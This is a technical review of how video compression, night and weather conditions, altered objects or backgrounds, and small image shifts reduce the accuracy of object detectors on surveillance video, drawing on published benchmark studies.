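H.264, a common video format in surveillance, divides each frame into small square blocks. The encoder predicts each block from its surroundings or from another frame and stores only the difference. It expresses this difference as a set of coarse and fine patterns and rounds the strength of each one. With a rounding step of 18, a pattern of strength 60 becomes 54. With a step of 144, it becomes 0 and the detail disappears. On a fixed camera, the background takes little data because the encoder can copy it from earlier frames. Moving objects require new data in every frame, so coarse rounding can damage the parts of the image a detector needs.

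Aqqa, Mantini and Shah (2019), in *Understanding How Video Quality Affects Object Detection Algorithms*, measured how compression affects object detectors. They recorded thirty uncompressed five-minute videos, indoors and outdoors, with a fixed dome camera, then compressed each one in 12 ways, combining four quality settings with three limits on the data rate. The quality setting, the constant rate factor (CRF), runs from 0 to 51, and higher values mean stronger compression. The table shows how much mAP four COCO-trained detectors lost with a limit of 2 megabits per second.

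| CRF | YOLOv3 | SSD512 | RetinaNet | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 17.9% | 16.8% | 21.8% | 31.5% |
| 35 | 22.6% | 25.5% | 29.1% | 38.2% |
| 41 | 33.9% | 42.2% | 49.0% | 54.0% |
| 47 | 55.4% | 69.3% | 77.7% | 78.2% |

Halving the data limit raised YOLOv3's loss from 17.9 to 23.0 per cent at CRF 29. It made almost no difference at CRF 47, presumably because the videos at CRF 47 already needed less than 1 megabit per second.

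YOLOv3's errors under the strongest compression were mainly misses. Its AP50 was 44.4. Ignoring badly placed boxes would have raised it only to 45.4, and also removing all class confusions and background errors would have raised it to 51.1. The remaining gap to 100 came from objects that YOLOv3 missed or scored too low. This analysis corrects errors one type at a time, with misses last, so it may overstate the share of misses.

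Compression lowered AP most for small objects. AP for the smallest tenth of trucks fell from 74 at the lightest compression to 15 at the strongest, while AP for the largest people fell only from 98 to 90.

Aqqa and colleagues measured these losses against each detector's output on the uncompressed video, not against human labels. If a weak detection of a handbag disappeared after compression, it counted as a miss even if there had never been a handbag. The percentages therefore measure how much the output changed rather than how much accuracy fell.

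Testing against human labels gives a milder result. O'Byrne, Sugrue and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Video Compression on the Performance of Object Detection Systems*, labelled people, bikes and vehicles in 50 surveillance videos and ran YOLOv5 on them at five compression levels. Detection performance barely declined up to CRF 37 but got clearly worse above that, especially in complex scenes with poor light and fast-moving objects. The two studies also used different detectors, but the choice of ground truth probably explains much of their disagreement at CRF 35 to 37.

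Moderate compression seems acceptable by day, but a setting that an installer chooses on a sunny afternoon may be too strong at night. Night video is noisier, and because noise changes from frame to frame, the encoder can't simply copy the background from the previous frame. It must use more data to encode the noise or round more coarsely.

Many cameras now offer H.265, the successor to H.264. *UAV-Based Human Body Detector Selection and Fusion for Geolocated Saliency Map Generation* (2024) reports that H.265 uses up to 50% less data for comparable quality. Detections may still differ, because engineers optimised these formats for how video looks to people, as *Machine vision-aware quality metrics for compressed image and video assessment* (2024) points out.

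*Impact of Video Compression Artifacts on Fisheye Camera Visual Perception Tasks* (2024) compared H.264 and H.265 compression on FishEye8K, a collection of images from fisheye surveillance cameras. At a moderate setting, mAP fell by around 1 per cent with H.264 and by more than 2 per cent with the standard form of H.265, which also produced smaller files. Part of H.265's saving in file size can therefore come with a small loss of accuracy, so it would be fairer to compare the formats at equal data rates than at equal settings.

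### Measured losses at night and in bad weather

The following figures all come from cameras on cars. They show how detectors respond to real darkness and weather, but the drop in performance may differ on a fixed camera, which usually hangs higher and doesn't blur the background by moving. The competition planned in DAODiS's *Domain-Adapted Object Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2019) would have included night and thermal surveillance video, but the organisers cancelled it.

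Michaelis and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN on daytime driving images from the BDD100K dataset. Its AP was 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night. A second detector, trained only on clear weather, scored 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. The rain score is weak evidence that the detector copes with rain, because many of the "rainy" images showed little more than a wet road.

Zhang, Han and colleagues trained Co-DETR, a much newer DETR-type detector, on 19,395 images from clear days and tested it in five conditions. The table shows the results.

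| Conditions (car cameras) | AP50, seven categories | Person | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 68.1 | 72.8 | 87.4 |
| Clear night | 50.4 | 61.6 | 75.9 |
| Fog by day | 43.4 | 48.5 | 67.5 |
| Rain at dusk | 40.8 | 38.7 | 77.6 |
| Rain at night | 18.3 | 14.7 | 44.8 |

At night in the rain, Co-DETR kept about half of its AP50 for cars but only a fifth for people. Headlights and tail lights may help it find cars in the dark, and people are also smaller. An average over categories would hide the larger drop for people.

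Darkness remained a problem for the newer design. Co-DETR lost 26 per cent of its score on clear nights, and the 2019 Faster R-CNN had lost 28 per cent, but these figures are not directly comparable because the first is AP50 and the second is plain AP. Each of the five conditions also has different pictures, so some of the differences between them may reflect harder scenes rather than weather.

The table doesn't cover raindrops on the lens. On a fixed camera, a raindrop can hide the same part of the street until it dries, so the detector misses anyone who stands there.

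### How DETR-type detectors lose objects to the background

To find out which errors caused the drop, Zhang, Han and colleagues applied increasingly strong artificial changes in weather and style to 2,000 random test images and counted the errors at each step. Co-DETR missed more objects with each increase, but it rarely confused categories, and its false positives stayed low or fell. *RT-SDGOD* found the same pattern in smaller, real-time detectors of this type.

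The proposed explanation starts with the features of the image patches. Comparing two patches with feature lists a and b gives a similarity of

(a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction. In clear images, a patch on a car resembled mainly other patches on the car. In versions with rain, fog or darkness, the same patch also resembled large parts of the background. Queries gather information by comparing themselves with these features, so if a car's features look much like the road's, the query assigned to it gathers a mixture of both and tends towards the answer "no object".

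The similarity maps are only selected examples, so a stronger test is whether improving the features helps the detector find objects it had missed. Zhang, Han and colleagues tested this by adding DINOv3, a large network trained on unlabeled images, whose features separate objects from background more reliably in bad weather. Adding it in two ways raised the average AP50 over the five conditions from 44.2 to 50.8, and the score for rainy nights from 18.3 to 29.0.

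This supports the explanation but does not prove it. Training Co-DETR to reproduce DINOv3's pattern of similarities, which addresses the suspected cause most directly, raised the average only to 45.8. Feeding DINOv3's information into the queries raised it to 50.4, but queries could benefit from a stronger network's features whatever the original fault was. Extra layers without DINOv3 had almost no effect, so added size alone does not explain the gain. Feeding in DINOv3's information also slowed the detector from 10.5 to 4.1 images per second on a data-centre graphics card.

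Other detectors besides DETR-type ones also mistake objects for background. YOLOv3 mostly missed objects in compressed video, and Miller and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet mistook most of the COCO objects they missed for background. Queries explain the error only in DETR-type detectors, but an operator would see much the same error with any of these models.

### Do artificial corruptions predict real losses?

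Artificial corruption lets researchers test a detector on the same labelled image with and without a fault, but the severity levels are not a consistent measure of how much the image changes. Becker, Weiss and colleagues applied 59 kinds of fault from three collections to COCO images and measured how far each one changed the pixels. At level 2, Gaussian blur from one collection changed pixels by roughly 16 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, while Gaussian blur from another changed them by roughly 4. Even within a single collection, frost changed the pixels slightly less at level 4 than at level 3. A claim that a detector "withstands blur up to level 3" is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the program that made the blur.

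Some losses also come from the test itself. Elastic distortion moves parts of the picture but not the labelled boxes, so a detector can lose AP for locating an object at its new position.

The COCO-C benchmark adds one fault at a time, while a night camera may produce noise, blur and compression together. COCO-C also applies motion blur to the whole image, but a fixed camera blurs moving cars and leaves parked ones sharp. Becker, Weiss and colleagues simulated hardware faults such as broken sensors and bad data cables, and found that accuracy could collapse abruptly in ways that the usual simulated corruptions do not represent well.

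Michaelis and colleagues tested more directly whether artificial corruption predicts real losses. If it does, a detector that improves on artificially corrupted images should also improve in real conditions. They trained Faster R-CNN on the original training images together with copies in the style of randomly chosen paintings, which changes textures but keeps the shapes.

| Test images | AP, ordinary training | AP, with painted copies |
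|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 36.3 | 34.6 |
| COCO-C | 18.2 | 20.4 |
| Cityscapes, thick artificial fog | 18.7 | 26.2 |
| BDD100K, real snow | 23.6 | 24.2 |
| BDD100K, real night | 21.5 | 22.5 |

The painted copies helped with every kind of fault, which is some evidence of a link, but by far the largest gain was on synthetic fog added to clear pictures. The gain was one point or less in real snow and at night. COCO-C may therefore show whether a change to a detector is likely to help in bad conditions, but not how many more objects it will detect on a particular street.

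A detector that keeps a larger share of its accuracy on corrupted images can still be less accurate on them. A detector trained only on the painted copies kept 65.6 per cent of its AP on COCO-C, more than either detector in the table, but its AP was lower than theirs on both the original images (21.5) and the corrupted ones (14.1).

### What training on altered images repairs

Training a detector on dark, blurred or noisy images often improves its accuracy only on images with the same fault. Michaelis and colleagues cite experiments with image classifiers in which training on one type of corruption did not improve accuracy on other types.

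More varied alterations have also had limited success. Zhang, Han and colleagues trained Co-DETR with each of six recent methods of this kind. The detector's average AP50 over the five weather conditions was 44.2 without any of them and ranged from 43.0 to 47.0 with them, with one method making it worse. The best method raised the score for rainy nights from 18.3 to 23.1, still about a third of the score on a clear day.

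Compression shows the limit of such training most clearly. When O'Byrne and colleagues retrained YOLOv5 on compressed images, its F1 score on heavily compressed video improved by at most 1 per cent. Either YOLOv5 could already detect objects despite most of the visible compression marks, or the encoder had removed the detail needed to detect them. Training can teach a detector to recognise a grey, grainy pedestrian, but it can't restore an outline that the camera never recorded or the encoder removed. In those cases, better lighting, a shorter exposure or a higher data rate is likely to help more than further training.

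## What happens when an object is moved, turned, resized or placed against another background?

A detector can miss an object in a clear picture because of where the object is. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos showed this in *The Elephant in the Room* (2018) by cutting an elephant out of one COCO photograph and pasting it at different places in another, which showed a living room. The detector found the elephant in some places and missed it in others, although the elephant itself did not change.

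Later experiments that changed one thing at a time suggest that moving an object usually has little effect, while turning it, shrinking it or putting it in front of an unusual background causes many more misses. Recent detectors have these problems too.

### Pasting an object across a scene

Rosenfeld and colleagues used COCO's hand-drawn outlines to copy only the object's pixels. They moved the copy across the whole picture ten pixels at a time, which gave about a thousand test images for a typical photograph. They ran five detectors on images made this way. The best was a Faster R-CNN with an AP of 43 on COCO.

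They saw three effects:

- The pasted object disappeared at some positions, or its confidence score changed sharply.
- Its category changed. At one spot the detector labelled the elephant as a chair.
- Detections elsewhere changed, even of objects that the elephant didn't touch. A cup and a book disappeared, and a chair became a couch.

Because elephants are rarely found in living rooms, "The Elephant in the Room" also tests objects copied to new places within the same photograph. Detectors still made errors, labelling a cow's foot near a television as a remote control, and the base of a half-hidden plant near someone's hand as a handbag or a cup.

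To estimate how often other detections change, they moved objects across 29 images in steps of five pixels and matched the boxes before and after pasting. The match score is

S = (sum of the IoUs of matched boxes) / max(boxes after − 1, boxes before)

The 1 stands for the pasted object's own box. If a photograph has five boxes and pasting removes one without changing the other four, S is 4/5, or 0.8. The table shows how many positions scored below various thresholds.

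| Positions with S below | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All positions | 20.6% | 31.3% | 53.7% | 75.6% |
| Pasted object covers at most a fifth of any detected object | 6.7% | 8.2% | 22.6% | 51.3% |
| Pasted object covers no detected object | 4.5% | 5.0% | 9.0% | 22.4% |

Most large changes happened because the pasted object covered something. Where it covered nothing, about one position in eleven still scored below 0.95. Losing one box in five is enough to put a score below that threshold. The last column also counts tiny shifts of a box, which hardly matter in practice. With only 29 images, these are rough estimates.

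### How one object can affect another

Rosenfeld and colleagues think the main cause is that the features a detector uses for one object also contain information about its surroundings. Their example is a half-hidden cat that YOLOv3 labelled as a zebra. Blacking out everything outside its bounding box did not change the label. When they also blacked out the parts of the box that weren't cat, the label became "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog". In this picture, at least, background pixels both inside and outside the box affected the label.

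Non-maximum suppression may spread a change to other boxes. If the elephant partly hides a chair and the chair's box disappears, a second chair box that had been suppressed can come back and may in turn suppress the box of the next chair. DETR-type detectors don't use non-maximum suppression, but one object can still affect another's box through attention between queries.

The detector may also have learned which objects tend to appear together, like a remote control and a television. Borji tested how well surroundings predict an object by training an image classifier on the area around COCO objects, with the objects removed. With a window twice the size of the object's box, it identified the missing object 69.7 per cent of the time. A classifier given only the object reached 86.7 per cent, and one given both reached at most 87.7 per cent. The surroundings contain plenty of information, but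 little that a clear view of the object doesn't already provide.

### Are the pasted edges to blame?

A cut-out has abrupt edges, which ordinary photographs rarely contain. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that detectors may fail on their images partly because they never trained on such edges. The published examples look worse than average because the researchers sorted their results by the number of new categories that appeared.

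Artificial edges can also cause detections rather than prevent them. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) tested Grounding DINO, which searches for whatever a user describes, with the description "object on the street". It detected 175 of 179 plain white ovals added to street scenes, but almost nothing where an image generator had filled the same kind of area with empty background. A white oval on a street is arguably an object, but the result suggests that a visible outline can be enough for a detection. In a pasting test, such an outline could make the object easier to find, and the test could then understate the harm from the new background.

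Borji pasted nine kinds of object into 100 fashion photographs and found no dramatic failure overall. Average AP50 ranged from 50.2 for Faster R-CNN to 65.1 for FCOS, a detector without anchors. Bears averaged 87.0 across the detectors, while surfboards averaged only 6.3. But Borji didn't test the same cut-outs in their normal surroundings, so the scores don't show how much the strange background lowered accuracy.

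Image generators can avoid the hard edge. *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (2025) replaces one object in a COCO photograph with a generated one, then classifies it as in or out of place by its location, its size and the objects around it. However, a detector may miss the new object because the generator drew it badly. The basic generator often did poorly on small objects, which matter most on a street camera.

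### Altering one object at a time

A cleaner test keeps the object's own pixels and repairs the picture around it. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) did this with 4,952 COCO validation images. They cut out one object per image, then turned, resized or moved it, and a separate neural network filled the hole with matching background. For turns, moves and enlargements, they used only images with enough room for the change and excluded cases where the object would overlap another labelled object.

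The researchers tested five COCO-trained detectors: Faster R-CNN, YOLO26M and three DETR-type models (Deformable DETR, D-FINE Large and RF-DETR Large). All used a confidence threshold of 0.25. For each kind of change, they measured AP50 at several strengths, took the area under the curve and divided it by the AP50 on the original images. A value of 1 means no average loss. For example, if AP50 is 60 on the originals and 48, 36 and 30 at three evenly spaced strengths, the average height of the curve is 37.5 and the value is 0.625.

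The table gives the averages over the five detectors, counting only the altered objects.

| Change to the object | AP50 kept | Misses | False positives | Reported boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turned | 0.57 | +93.5% | +6.1% | −30.2% |
| Shrunk | 0.81 | +106.2% | −17.9% | −18.9% |
| Moved | 0.94 | +16.4% | −19.8% | −9.3% |
| Enlarged | 1.05 | −8.5% | +4.7% | +4.6% |

Moving an object did little harm on average, but the effect varied by detector. Misses barely changed for YOLO26M and rose by 40.7 per cent for Faster R-CNN. Newer detectors therefore don't seem to rely heavily on objects being near the centre, where they tend to appear in COCO images. Moving one object is a different test from shifting the whole picture, which changes how everything lines up with the detector's grid.

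A car shrunk to half size has less detail and also looks too small beside the other cars, and this test can't separate the two effects. Enlarged objects are out of proportion too, yet the detectors found them slightly more often, which suggests that the loss of detail matters more.

The percentage increase in misses depends on how many objects a detector missed at the start. Five more misses per hundred objects is a 100 per cent increase for a detector that started with 5, but only a 12.5 per cent increase for one that started with 40. Shrinking the objects raised Deformable DETR's misses by 41.4 per cent and RF-DETR's by 123.0 per cent, but this alone doesn't show that Deformable DETR finds more of the shrunken objects.

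### Why turning an object does so much damage

In ContextShift, accuracy fell sharply when an object was rotated by 45 or 90 degrees, partly recovered at 180 degrees and fell again towards 270. An upside-down object keeps its rough outline because its vertical and horizontal parts stay vertical and horizontal, while a quarter turn swaps them.

Lost detail can't explain the drop at 90 degrees, because a quarter turn only rearranges the pixels. *Measuring the Impact of Rotation Equivariance on Aerial Object Detection* (2025) also found that the detector RTMDet became less accurate when researchers turned whole aerial images by multiples of 90 degrees, even though aerial views have no natural "up".

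Much of the accuracy lost when an object is rotated probably comes from the change in the object's own appearance, although ContextShift treats rotation as a change in the object's relation to its surroundings. Borji flipped whole COCO images upside down, which kept that relation the same (a car was still on its road). All four detectors still lost more than half their AP, slightly more than they lost on blurred images.

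| Detector | AP, original | AP, upside down | AP, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 36.4 | 15.5 | 17.1 |
| RetinaNet | 40.0 | 18.7 | 21.5 |
| FCOS | 42.8 | 19.1 | 21.0 |
| SSD512 | 29.3 | 12.1 | 15.1 |

The drop in AP depended strongly on the kind of object. For cars, FCOS's AP fell from 43.0 on upright images with the background removed to 3.5 when the cars were upside down. For frisbees, it fell from 58.1 to 51.1. A frisbee looks much the same either way up, so turning the scene upside down has little effect on how well it is detected.

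Real objects also turn in depth. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 30 detailed 3D models, including buses, fire trucks and traffic lights, from random angles and distances. They mainly tested Inception-v3, which classifies whole images and does not draw boxes around objects. It correctly classified 83.2 per cent of ordinary views, but for the median object it correctly classified only 3.1 per cent of the random views. Many of the random views were extreme, with vehicles on their roofs or almost touching the camera.

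Smaller turns could cause errors too. The researchers started from poses that Inception-v3 recognised and tried 100 random changes along each axis. In the median case, the smallest turn that caused an error was between 8 and 10 degrees. This shows that recognised poses are often close to poses that cause errors, but not that every 8-degree turn causes an error.

Alcorn and colleagues report only one result for a detector. They tested YOLOv3 on poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 0.9 confidence, using 13 kinds of object that COCO also covers, and YOLOv3 failed on 75.5 per cent of the poses. Its error rate on random poses could be quite different, because another network had already misclassified these ones.

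Ordinary street cameras rarely show objects turned by 90 degrees, because cars stay on their wheels and most people stand upright. Rotation matters for a fisheye camera on a ceiling, which shows people at every angle. It may also matter for a camera meant to detect falls, since a person lying across the view is turned by about 90 degrees.

### Removing the background

Detectors can find large objects without much background. Zlotnikov and colleagues replaced everything around the labelled objects with a plain colour, and the detectors kept 95 per cent of their AP50 on average, although misses rose by 13.3 per cent. They kept 91 per cent with a smooth gradient and 82 per cent with soft, cloudy noise. YOLO26M improved slightly on plain colours, in both AP50 and misses.

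Borji had found much the same with older detectors. Removing the background but keeping all the objects changed AP by at most 1.2 points, and two of the four detectors improved. Borji then placed each object alone on a white background.

| FCOS | AP, all objects | AP, small | AP, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 42.8 | 26.5 | 54.5 |
| Background removed, all objects kept | 43.6 | 22.1 | 58.7 |
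| One object alone on white | 34.5 | 8.5 | 55.2 |

Small objects lost about two thirds of their AP when shown alone, while large ones lost none. Most of that loss appeared only when the neighbouring objects were removed as well. A distant car may therefore be easier to detect in a row of cars than by itself, though Borji didn't test this directly.

Cropping each picture to the object's box lowered accuracy far more, with FCOS falling to an AP of 14.3. The missing background can't explain this drop, since the object alone on white had no background either. Filling the whole picture with one object also changes its apparent size, and many of the small crops were hard even for Borji to recognise.

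### Replacing it with another photograph

A misleading background seems to do more harm than an empty one. Zlotnikov and colleagues took new backgrounds from Places365, a collection of photographs sorted into 365 kinds of scene, and ranked each pairing by how often the object and the scene occur together. To count this, they ran a detector on about 1.8 million of the photographs. Their measure, normalised pointwise mutual information, is

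NPMI = log[P(o, s) / (P(o) · P(s))] / (−log P(o, s))

where P(o) is the share of photographs with the object, P(s) is the share with the scene and P(o, s) is the share with both. Suppose 10 per cent of photographs show a street, 20 per cent contain a car and 8 per cent show both. Chance alone would put a car on a street in 2 per cent of photographs, so the ratio is 4 and the NPMI is 0.55. An NPMI of 0 means that the two occur together as often as chance predicts. In the actual data, pizza scores 0.87 with a pizzeria and −0.18 with a Zen garden.

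The main test used 1,079 photographs that contained a single labelled object, each with 30 different backgrounds.

| Detector | AP50 kept | Misses | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26M | 0.93 | +158.6% | −47.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.89 | +227.1% | −41.8% |
| D-FINE Large | 0.87 | +151.5% | −33.2% |
| Deformable DETR | 0.81 | +90.2% | −60.8% |
| RF-DETR Large | 0.78 | +183.9% | −53.2% |

AP alone would hide much of this, since Faster R-CNN kept 89% of its AP50 while its misses more than tripled. If it had missed 5 of every 100 lone objects before, it would now miss about 16. The drop in false positives probably offset some of the loss in AP.

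When the researchers moved all the labelled objects in a photograph to the new background together and checked one of them, misses rose less, by 23.5 to 71.8 per cent. The neighbouring objects may have helped the detector. Lone objects are probably also easier to detect to begin with, so a few extra misses produce a large percentage increase.

### Is the box missing, or is its score too low?

A lower threshold can recover these objects only if the detector still outputs a box for them. Zlotnikov and colleagues conclude that in most cases it doesn't, because it forms no candidate.

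A box counts as a candidate if the detector outputs it with a score of at least 0.01 and its IoU with the object is at least 0.5. The study compared the number of objects that had a candidate before and after the background was changed. For objects that had one both times, it also compared the highest candidate score. The table divides the pairings into fifths by NPMI.

| How often object and scene occur together | Objects with a candidate | Score of the best candidate |
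|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| Second | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| Middle | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| Fourth | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| Highest fifth | −9.9% | −0.6% |

In each fifth, the number of objects with a candidate detection fell by more than the score did. A plot of each object's best score showed that the lost objects had dropped to zero rather than to middling values. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 recovered only some of them.

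This shows that many objects would be missed at any sensible threshold. It's weaker evidence that the detector never produced the right box. Suppose ten objects each have a box scoring 0.6, and a new background cuts two of those scores to 0.005. The number of objects with a candidate falls by 20 per cent and the average score of the other eight stays at 0.6, even though only scores have changed. Something similar may have happened here, since Miller and colleagues found well-placed but low-scoring boxes for most of the COCO objects that two older detectors missed.

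The conclusion also fits some changes better than others. It fits shrinking well, where candidates fell by 7.7 per cent and scores by 1.2 per cent. With artificial backgrounds, both fell by similar amounts. The figures for turned objects are puzzling, because falls of 1.6 per cent in candidates and 1.4 per cent in scores can't explain why misses nearly doubled. These figures may cover every object in the image instead of only the turned one. Or they may include boxes with the wrong category, which would mean the detector found many turned objects but misclassified them.

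### Checks against pasting artefacts

Zlotnikov and colleagues softened each cut-out's edge, matched its brightness to the new background and blurred it slightly. To test whether this processing caused the drop in recall, they repeated the experiment with five settings, from a raw cut-out to heavy blending. The size of the drop varied, but unusual backgrounds reduced recall in all five.

Pasting alone can't explain the difference between the fifths in the table above. All of them went through the same pasting, yet the middle fifth lost only 3.6 per cent of its candidates and the lowest fifth lost 22.5 per cent. The researchers also ranked the backgrounds by a meaningless measure, the similarity of the letters in two written descriptions. Misses still rose because the backgrounds had changed, but they no longer followed any pattern across the ranking.

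In the most convincing check, the researchers ranked 36,335 objects in unedited COCO photographs by how well they fit their scene. In the fifth that fit worst, AP50 was 23 to 35 per cent lower than in the middle fifth, and misses were 29 to 66 per cent more common. Objects in unusual places may also be smaller or more often hidden, so the scene isn't necessarily the cause, but the result agrees with the pasting test.

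It's less clear why detectors also do worse on objects that fit their scene very well. In untouched photographs, misses were 8 to 23 per cent higher in the best-fitting fifth than in the middle fifth. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that a pasted object falls outside the narrow range of light, size and arrangement that the detector has learned for a familiar scene, but that can't fully explain the misses in untouched photographs. Crowding is a simpler possibility, since the scenes that books fit best, such as libraries, are full of small, overlapping books.

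### False positives from a new background

ContextShift can't show whether a new background causes false positives. It pasted objects onto backgrounds chosen to contain no detectable objects, so that any detection would belong to the pasted object. These backgrounds were unusually unlikely to produce false positives, which may be why false positives fell by 33 to 61 per cent.

A dustbin that the detector mistakes for a person stays in a fixed camera's view, whereas a photograph containing it would probably have been left out of the benchmark. The results therefore suggest that detectors may miss objects in unfamiliar scenes, but they do not show that false positives will be rare.

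Detectors can react to a background even when it contains no objects. In Borji's test with one object per picture, SSD512 produced 2.2 million boxes for 36,781 objects on a white background and 3.6 million on random noise. Faster R-CNN produced about 210,000 in both cases. Most of these boxes probably had low confidence scores, so a normal threshold would remove many of them.

### Training on altered images

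Zlotnikov and colleagues also tested whether training could reduce the misses. They retrained YOLO26M on COCO plus about 11,000 altered images (9 per cent more), using one kind of change at a time. On 990 unaltered images, the models trained with altered images missed 9 to 22 per cent fewer objects than a copy retrained on COCO alone. The biggest improvement came from unrealistic backgrounds of cloudy noise.

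This result may look better than it is, because the models also reported 22 to 36 per cent more boxes, and a detector that reports more boxes at the same threshold will usually miss fewer objects. The paper also reports that AP50, which normally accounts for false positives, rose from 0.877 to as much as 0.904. But in every row, the AP50 and the number of misses per image add up to exactly 1, as with 0.877 and 0.123, so the "AP50" is probably just the share of objects found, which doesn't account for false positives.

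Training helped a model mostly with the kind of image change included in its training. The table shows how much of its AP50 each model kept on the altered images.

| Test | Trained on COCO alone | Also trained on this change |
|---|---|---|
| Turned objects | 0.594 | 0.823 |
| Shrunken objects | 0.815 | 0.935 |
| New backgrounds | 0.346 | 0.385 |

The 0.346 for new backgrounds is far below the 0.93 that YOLO26M kept in the main test, so the two tests evidently measured different things. In this comparison, training recovered more than half of the loss from turning and shrinking objects but very little of the loss from new backgrounds.

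The paper also reports that training on new backgrounds improved results on the other changes by 11.3 points. That figure compares an average over four tests with an average over five, and the extra test is the hardest. On the same four tests, the model trained on COCO alone averages 0.872 and the model trained on new backgrounds averages 0.879, so the gain is less than one point.

Training on turned objects is useful only if it includes many different objects. Alcorn and colleagues trained an older classifier, AlexNet, on strange poses of their 30 object models. Its error rate fell to 6.7 per cent on new poses of those models but was still 89.2 per cent on other models of the same kinds of object. Training on ContextShift's thousands of turned objects did help with objects in new photographs. For a ceiling camera, a few hundred people at various angles would therefore probably make better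 training material than one person photographed from every side.

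## Why can shifting the picture by a few pixels change a detection?

Shifting the whole picture by one pixel can change the detections, even though nobody would notice the shift and, unlike moving a single object, it leaves every object in the same surroundings. Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, shifted COCO images by at most one pixel. The AP50 of a Faster R-CNN ranged from 55.7 to 62.1, depending on which shift they chose for each image.

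An ideal detector would be shift-equivariant, which means that moving the picture moves the boxes by the same amount and changes nothing else. If S is a shift, x an image and f the detector, then

f(S(x)) = S(f(x))

A classifier gives one answer for the whole image, so the matching property is shift invariance, f(S(x)) = f(x).

### How a network loses track of position

Convolution is shift-equivariant, apart from effects at the edges, because it applies the same filter at every position. If the picture moves one pixel to the right, the filter's outputs do too. The network loses this property when it makes its grid coarser by keeping only every second value, which most networks do several times to save computation.

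*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives a small example using a row of eight values, 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1. Keeping the larger value of each successive pair produces 0 1 0 1. If the row is first shifted one place to the left, with the value that drops off one end returning at the other, it becomes 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0. Every pair now contains a 1, so the result is 1 1 1 1 and the alternating pattern is lost.

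The operation has two steps, and only the second makes the output sensitive to small shifts. The first step takes the maximum of every neighbouring pair, including overlapping ones, which gives 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1, and this row shifts along with the input. The second step keeps every other value, which gives 0 1 0 1 or 1 1 1 1, depending on whether it starts at the first value or the second.

A shift of two places only moves the old result by one place. The row becomes 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 and the result is 1 0 1 0. Each further halving of the grid doubles the shift needed for an exact match, to 8 pixels after three halvings and 32 after five. YOLO26's grids have spacings of 8, 16 and 32 pixels at the usual input size. By this reasoning, only 1 in 64 whole-pixel shifts preserves the features on the finest grid, and only 1 in 1,024 preserves those on the coarsest. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural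 Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) still found this periodic pattern in a classifier they had redesigned to ignore position.

### Blurring before skipping

The sampling theorem explains the failure. To record a repeating pattern, a grid needs at least two samples per repeat. Detail too fine for the grid shows up as a false, coarser pattern. This effect, called aliasing, also makes wheels in films appear to spin backwards.

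The standard remedy is a low-pass filter, a slight blur that removes the finest detail before the network discards any values. In the example, the filter replaces each value in 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. Keeping every second value then gives either 0.5 1 0.5 1 or 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75. These results have the same average but still differ by 0.25 at each position, compared with up to 1 without the filter. The filtered pattern repeats every four places, so keeping every second value gives two samples per repeat, which is right at the sampling limit.

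Zhang added this kind of filter, called BlurPool, to several standard classifiers. In ResNet-50, it raised the share of images classified the same way at two different shifts by 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points, depending on the strength of the blur. Doubling the number of layers raised that share by only 0.6 points. The filter also improved accuracy slightly, although blurring discards detail.

Blurring can't fully solve the problem, because networks also apply cut-offs that pass on large values and suppress small ones. Azulay and Weiss (2018) illustrate this in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* by comparing a single bright point at two neighbouring positions.

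| Step | Original position | One place to the left |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| After blurring | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 |
| Every second value | 0 4 4 0 | 1 6 1 0 |
| Only values above 5 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 6 0 0 |

After the third step, both rows add up to 8, so a later layer that averaged each row would get the same answer for both. The cut-off then removes the point from one row and keeps it in the other. Whether this happens in a real network depends on the filters and cut-offs it has learned.

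### One-pixel changes in classifiers

Azulay and Weiss measured how often a tiny change alters a classifier's answer, using 1,000 random images from the ImageNet collection and six trained networks. They made the change in four ways:

- They cut a square out of the image, then moved the square one pixel diagonally.
- They shrank the image to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel.
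- They did the same but filled the background with colours from the image's edge.
- They left the shrunken image in place and enlarged it by one pixel.

The predictions of VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 changed for 5 to 14 per cent of images with the moved square and for 11 to 29 per cent with the black background. The shifts were fixed rather than chosen to cause errors. Two versions of ResNet-50 from different software packages had rates of 6 and 14 per cent with the moved square, so a network's design alone doesn't determine how sensitive it is.

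Classifiers usually train on randomly cropped images, but Azulay and Weiss found that this teaches them to ignore small shifts mainly in pictures like those in the training set. Predictions hardly ever changed for images that closely matched training images, but changed up to 30 per cent of the time for unusual ones. Shrinking the picture also made predictions less stable. A one-pixel change altered about 10 per cent of them when the picture was near the expected size of 220 pixels, and about 30 per cent at 100 pixels.

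If detectors behave like classifiers, they will be more sensitive to small shifts on fixed-camera video than on COCO, because the video looks less like the training images and its objects are smaller. This is an inference from results on classifiers.

Dropping the coarser grids altogether does work. Azulay and Weiss trained a small classifier that never skips values, and its answers didn't change when the picture moved. It was about as accurate as the ordinary version, but the images were only 32 pixels wide. Large images would require too much computation.

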